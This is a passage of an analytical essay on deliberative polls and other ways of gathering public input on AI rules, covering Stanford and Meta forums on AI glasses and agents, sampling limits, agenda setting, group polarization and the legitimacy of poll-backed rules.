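In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The lab (2026) reports that after deliberation, support for letting wearers decide when the glasses record rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to glasses that watch constantly and automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Some participants made an exception for disabled people, who might want a constant description of their surroundings without giving permission each time.

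Participants also came to want more rules. Support for having no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. The share in favour of government rules for public places rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the average rating hardly changed, so it isn't clear that participants moved towards that option.

The same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were partners. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to riskier uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025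 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Neither summary gives percentages, so "favoured" could mean 55% or 85% of participants. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, says more companies will join a 2026 forum.

A month earlier the lab had held a deliberative poll about legislation instead of products. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes discussions of Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in employment, health care and housing. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that develop and use such systems. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups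 of 273 and 67.

The Colorado group has only 52 people. If half of them supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, even with perfect random selection. In a single survey, the group would have to differ from its control group by at least about 18 points for the difference to be detectable. Asking the same people twice helps, because researchers can compare each person's second answer with their first, but the group is still too small to detect a modest change of opinion with much confidence.

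### Whether discussion pushes people to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* that people who discuss a question together tend to end up with a more extreme version of their initial view. If most members lean one way, the group hears more arguments for that side, and people who want the others' approval shift toward that side too. If Sunstein is right, the second survey in a deliberative poll might record group pressure more than reflection.

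The glasses forum allows a rough check. Participants rated 22 proposals on what the glasses should record, now and in ten years, and on who should decide about their use in public, at work or school, and in private. The average rating changed significantly for nine proposals, and for eight of those it moved further from the midpoint in the direction it already leaned. The exception was letting companies decide about glasses at work or school, which participants came to oppose slightly less.

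Sunstein's theory predicts this, but good arguments could have the same result. If most people begin by disliking glasses that are always recording, and the best arguments support their view, some of the minority will change their minds and the average will move further in that direction. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the small groups. If polarization caused the shift, each group should move further in the direction it already leaned, even though all the groups read the same briefing. If good arguments caused it, groups that started out in favour and groups that started out against should move in the same direction.

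Meta's 2023 forum had 166 small groups, according to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, so such a comparison would be feasible. The published averages contain some evidence against polarization, since people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved towards each other. CDDRL also reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many questions in an earlier deliberative poll about American elections.

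Sunstein himself thought deliberative polls were less vulnerable than ordinary discussions. A moderator keeps one side from dominating, the briefing supplies arguments the group might not think of, and participants never have to agree on a verdict. These safeguards depend on a balanced briefing, so it matters who writes it.

### Who sets the agenda

Participants in the glasses forum could choose between glasses that record by themselves, glasses that ask the wearer first and glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to. None of these options gives bystanders a say. Participants noticed this, and some worried about recording people who didn't want to be recorded. But they could only rate the proposals they were given, so the 85.5% who supported giving the wearer control may include many who would have preferred a rule that protected bystanders.

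Organisers can also settle a question by leaving it off the agenda. Meta's summary of the Industry-Wide Forum lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't yet release such agents would have trouble answering either.

The risk of biased briefing is more worrying when a company sponsors the forum. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and all four have many Meta users. The share of people who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation in all ten national samples from Meta's 2023 to 2025 forums, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. A control group can show that the forum caused such a rise, but not whether a fair briefing or a flattering one produced it.

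One innocent explanation is that people warm to a technology once they know what it can do. CDDRL describes a deliberative poll by Arnesen and colleagues about governments using AI to place refugees, get people off welfare and decide on parole. Participants who learned about these uses also became more supportive, even though the poll wasn't about a company's product. But Fishkin and Siu worked on both this poll and Meta's, so it isn't entirely independent evidence about the lab's briefings.

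The lab's main safeguard is to have outsiders check the materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included academics and two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP was also a partner in the project. It announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined the lab and the companies and had developed its own survey in close partnership with the forum. CIP may have checked the briefing scrupulously, but a sceptic would prefer a reviewer with no part in the event.

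Malkin and Alnemr examine deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, including what each company wanted from its project and what resulted. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly could consider whether to build a system at all, although somebody would still have to set its first agenda.

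### Who takes part, and how long their opinions last

Chang and colleagues write that their weighted results apply to the general population of each country. They weighted for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but about nine in ten of the people YouGov interviewed didn't take part in the forum. Some weren't interested, and others agreed to be considered but didn't turn up. YouGov's panels also consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, so the people it interviewed weren't strictly a random sample.

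The control group doesn't solve this, because its members had also volunteered. Comparing the two groups can show how deliberation affects people who volunteer to spend a weekend discussing chatbots, but not whether those people resemble everyone else. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, which suggests they were unusually curious. Dropout can also be a problem. *Deliberating AI in India* reports a national poll in which 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the second survey.

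Even so, a deliberative poll usually starts from a more representative sample than a coded list does. Nobody selected the people in the 1,126 incident reports to represent a wider population, and the 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed were all Claude users.

Critics also ask whether the changes last. In a follow-up to America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants and the control group voted differently about a year later. That is encouraging, but voting is different from deciding how a chatbot should behave. Fishkin could also reply that fading matters little if the aim is to find out what people think while they have the arguments in mind.

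The results of a deliberative poll can become outdated as AI and the laws governing it change. In Meta's 2023 forum, 49.8% of the American participants said before deliberation that AI had a positive effect on their lives, and 54.4% said so afterwards. In the 2025 forum, which had different participants, the figures were 38.2% and 47.2%, so opinion after deliberation in 2025 was less favourable than opinion before deliberation in 2023. GovTech reports that Colorado postponed enforcing its AI law until 30 June 2026, and that a working group then approved a framework for revising it. A developer or legislator who relies on a deliberative poll therefore needs to check what has changed since it was held.

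### Surveys, public drafting and AI delegates

A company can reach far more people if it leaves out the deliberation. For its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points. Unlike the company's interviews with Claude users, the survey included people who don't use AI.

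Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Respondents could also flag any number of 20 possible harms, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job losses. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures aren't comparable, for much the same reason that the hopes and worries in its interviews aren't.

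A sample of this size makes chance errors tiny but does not reduce the effects of wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls with differently worded questions. Between 55% and 77% of adults, depending on the poll, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A majority was worried in every poll, but a politician who wanted to exaggerate or play down the worry could pick the figure that suited them.

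Pollsters can give respondents arguments without holding a discussion. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a survey that presented arguments for and against 79 economic policies. This is cheaper than a weekend forum, but respondents who find the arguments confusing can't ask an expert about them. CSAIP, which combines opinion research with policy design, says that the most popular policies may not be the best.

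Other projects let the public write the options. In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and CIP asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and trained a model on the resulting list of principles. The list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tested a longer process. GPT-4 turned points of agreement from public discussions into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public refined before a final vote.

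In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. Where participants disagreed with the document, OpenAI decided whether to change it. It revised some parts in response and left others as they were.

Public drafting solves part of the agenda problem but brings back the problems of coding. Whoever combines "don't lie" with "admit when you don't know" decides that the two are the same value. A vote on the combined statement can't show that some people supported only half of it.

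A newer proposal is to have AI agents deliberate for people. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, describes a study with 746 participants. Most preferred taking part themselves, but participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model. In other experiments, agents had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so a person could gain power over the outcome by writing such instructions. Agents also can't replace the part of a deliberative poll that matters most here, which is finding out what people think after they hear the arguments. If a woman's agent changes its position in response to a good argument, she still hasn't heard the argument, and nobody has learned what she would think of it.

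### A legitimate rule can still be wrong

Deliberative polling adds three things that coded lists usually lack: a sample chosen to represent a population, information about the choice, and exposure to other people's reasons. Together they can support an argument about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept it as fairly made:

1. Companies' decisions about AI affect many people who have no say in them.
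2. People who disagree about the right rule can still accept one that a fair sample of them supports after hearing both sides.
3. Where reasonable people disagree, companies should follow rules that they can accept in this way.
4. So if a deliberative poll supports a rule, companies have a reason to adopt it.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Siu (2025) complains in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of people often decides the rules for AI behind closed doors. Premise 2 is about what people would accept, so researchers could test it by asking people who weren't at a forum whether they accept its results. Fewer might well accept them if a company were involved, since only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

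Premise 3, the bridge premise, draws on the idea that a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning that led to it, not from merely adding up preferences. Weinberg (2026) attributes this idea to deliberative democrats in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, and adds that people must be able to trace how the discussion affected the outcome. A company that holds a forum and then does what it had planned anyway gains no legitimacy from the forum.

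The premise also has limits. It doesn't cover people whom the sample left out, such as a Kenyan who uses a chatbot whose rules Americans discussed. And it applies only where reasonable people disagree, so somebody has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. Before the 2023 forum, 53.5% of Brazilian participants approved of chatbots drawing perspectives from a user's national organisations regardless of those organisations' human rights records, compared with 43.7% afterwards. Even if approval had risen after an equally fair discussion, it would still be wrong for a chatbot to repeat a ministry's slanders about a minority.

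Whether an informed majority is likely to be right depends on how likely each member is to be right, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically in 1785. Suppose that 319 people choose independently between two rules. If each has a 55% chance of picking the better rule, the majority will pick it about 96% of the time, but if each has only a 45% chance, the majority will pick the worse rule just as often. Discussion may improve each person's chances by correcting factual mistakes. It also makes their choices less independent, since everyone has read the same briefing, and a mistake in it could mislead them all.

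Researchers can check afterwards whether people answered factual questions better than chance, but they have no answer key for whether chatbots should seem human. Average support for human-like chatbots rose from 4.80 to 5.57 in Spain and fell from 5.20 to 4.77 in Germany. If one answer is right for both countries, deliberation moved at least one of them further from it. If the right answer depends on what each country prefers, both polls may have worked well, but the polls can't establish the moral view that the answer depends on those preferences.

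### What coders can put on the agenda

Participants in a deliberative poll can only rank the options that organisers give them, and coding is a good way to find options the organisers would otherwise miss. A coder could read the discussions about AI glasses and label and group the worries about passers-by. The lab could then add a proposal that glasses may not record people who object, and see whether participants still support the wearer's control when they compare the two.

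The PRISM answers could improve the questions about human likeness too. One respondent wanted compassion from an AI while knowing that it has no feelings. Meta's participants rated chatbots that were "as humanlike as possible", a phrase that covers both a kind tone and a pretence of caring. Organisers who had read the coded answers could have asked about each separately. A single respondent's answer is enough reason to include an option in the poll, since the poll will show how many others support it.

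When coding is used to choose the agenda for a deliberative forum, the coder has to keep rare views visible. Weinberg gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them are worried about a particular immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might put those 200 comments under "community impact" or leave them out. Nobody at a later forum could vote on that concern, however fair the discussion was. A long list of narrow codes is therefore safer for choosing an agenda than a short list of broad ones, and the percentage of comments under each code hardly matters.

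Incident reports can supply warnings as well as options. People discussing whether chatbots should give medical advice ought to know about the man with bromide poisoning and the mother who can't find out how much paracetamol to give her baby. The mother's case won't be in an incident database, so the people who write the briefing need other sources.

After deliberation, participants may still be wrong, and anyone who thinks so has to give reasons, as in reflective equilibrium. The four methods start from different material and need different moral premises:

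| Method | Input | Output | Bridge premise it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Incident reports, open answers or conversations | Categories of harms, wants or expressed values, sometimes with counts | What people report as harmful, or say they want, gives developers a reason to act on it |
| Representative survey | A sample's answers to fixed questions | Estimates of how many people hold each opinion now | Developers should follow the public's present opinions |
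| Deliberative poll | A sample's ratings before and after briefing and discussion | Estimates of what people support once they know more and have heard the arguments | Where reasonable people disagree, developers should follow what a fair and informed sample supports |
| Reflective equilibrium | Moral judgements, principles and background theories | Principles that fit the judgements, with reasons for them | The starting judgements deserve some trust, and developers should act on principles that survive the adjustment |
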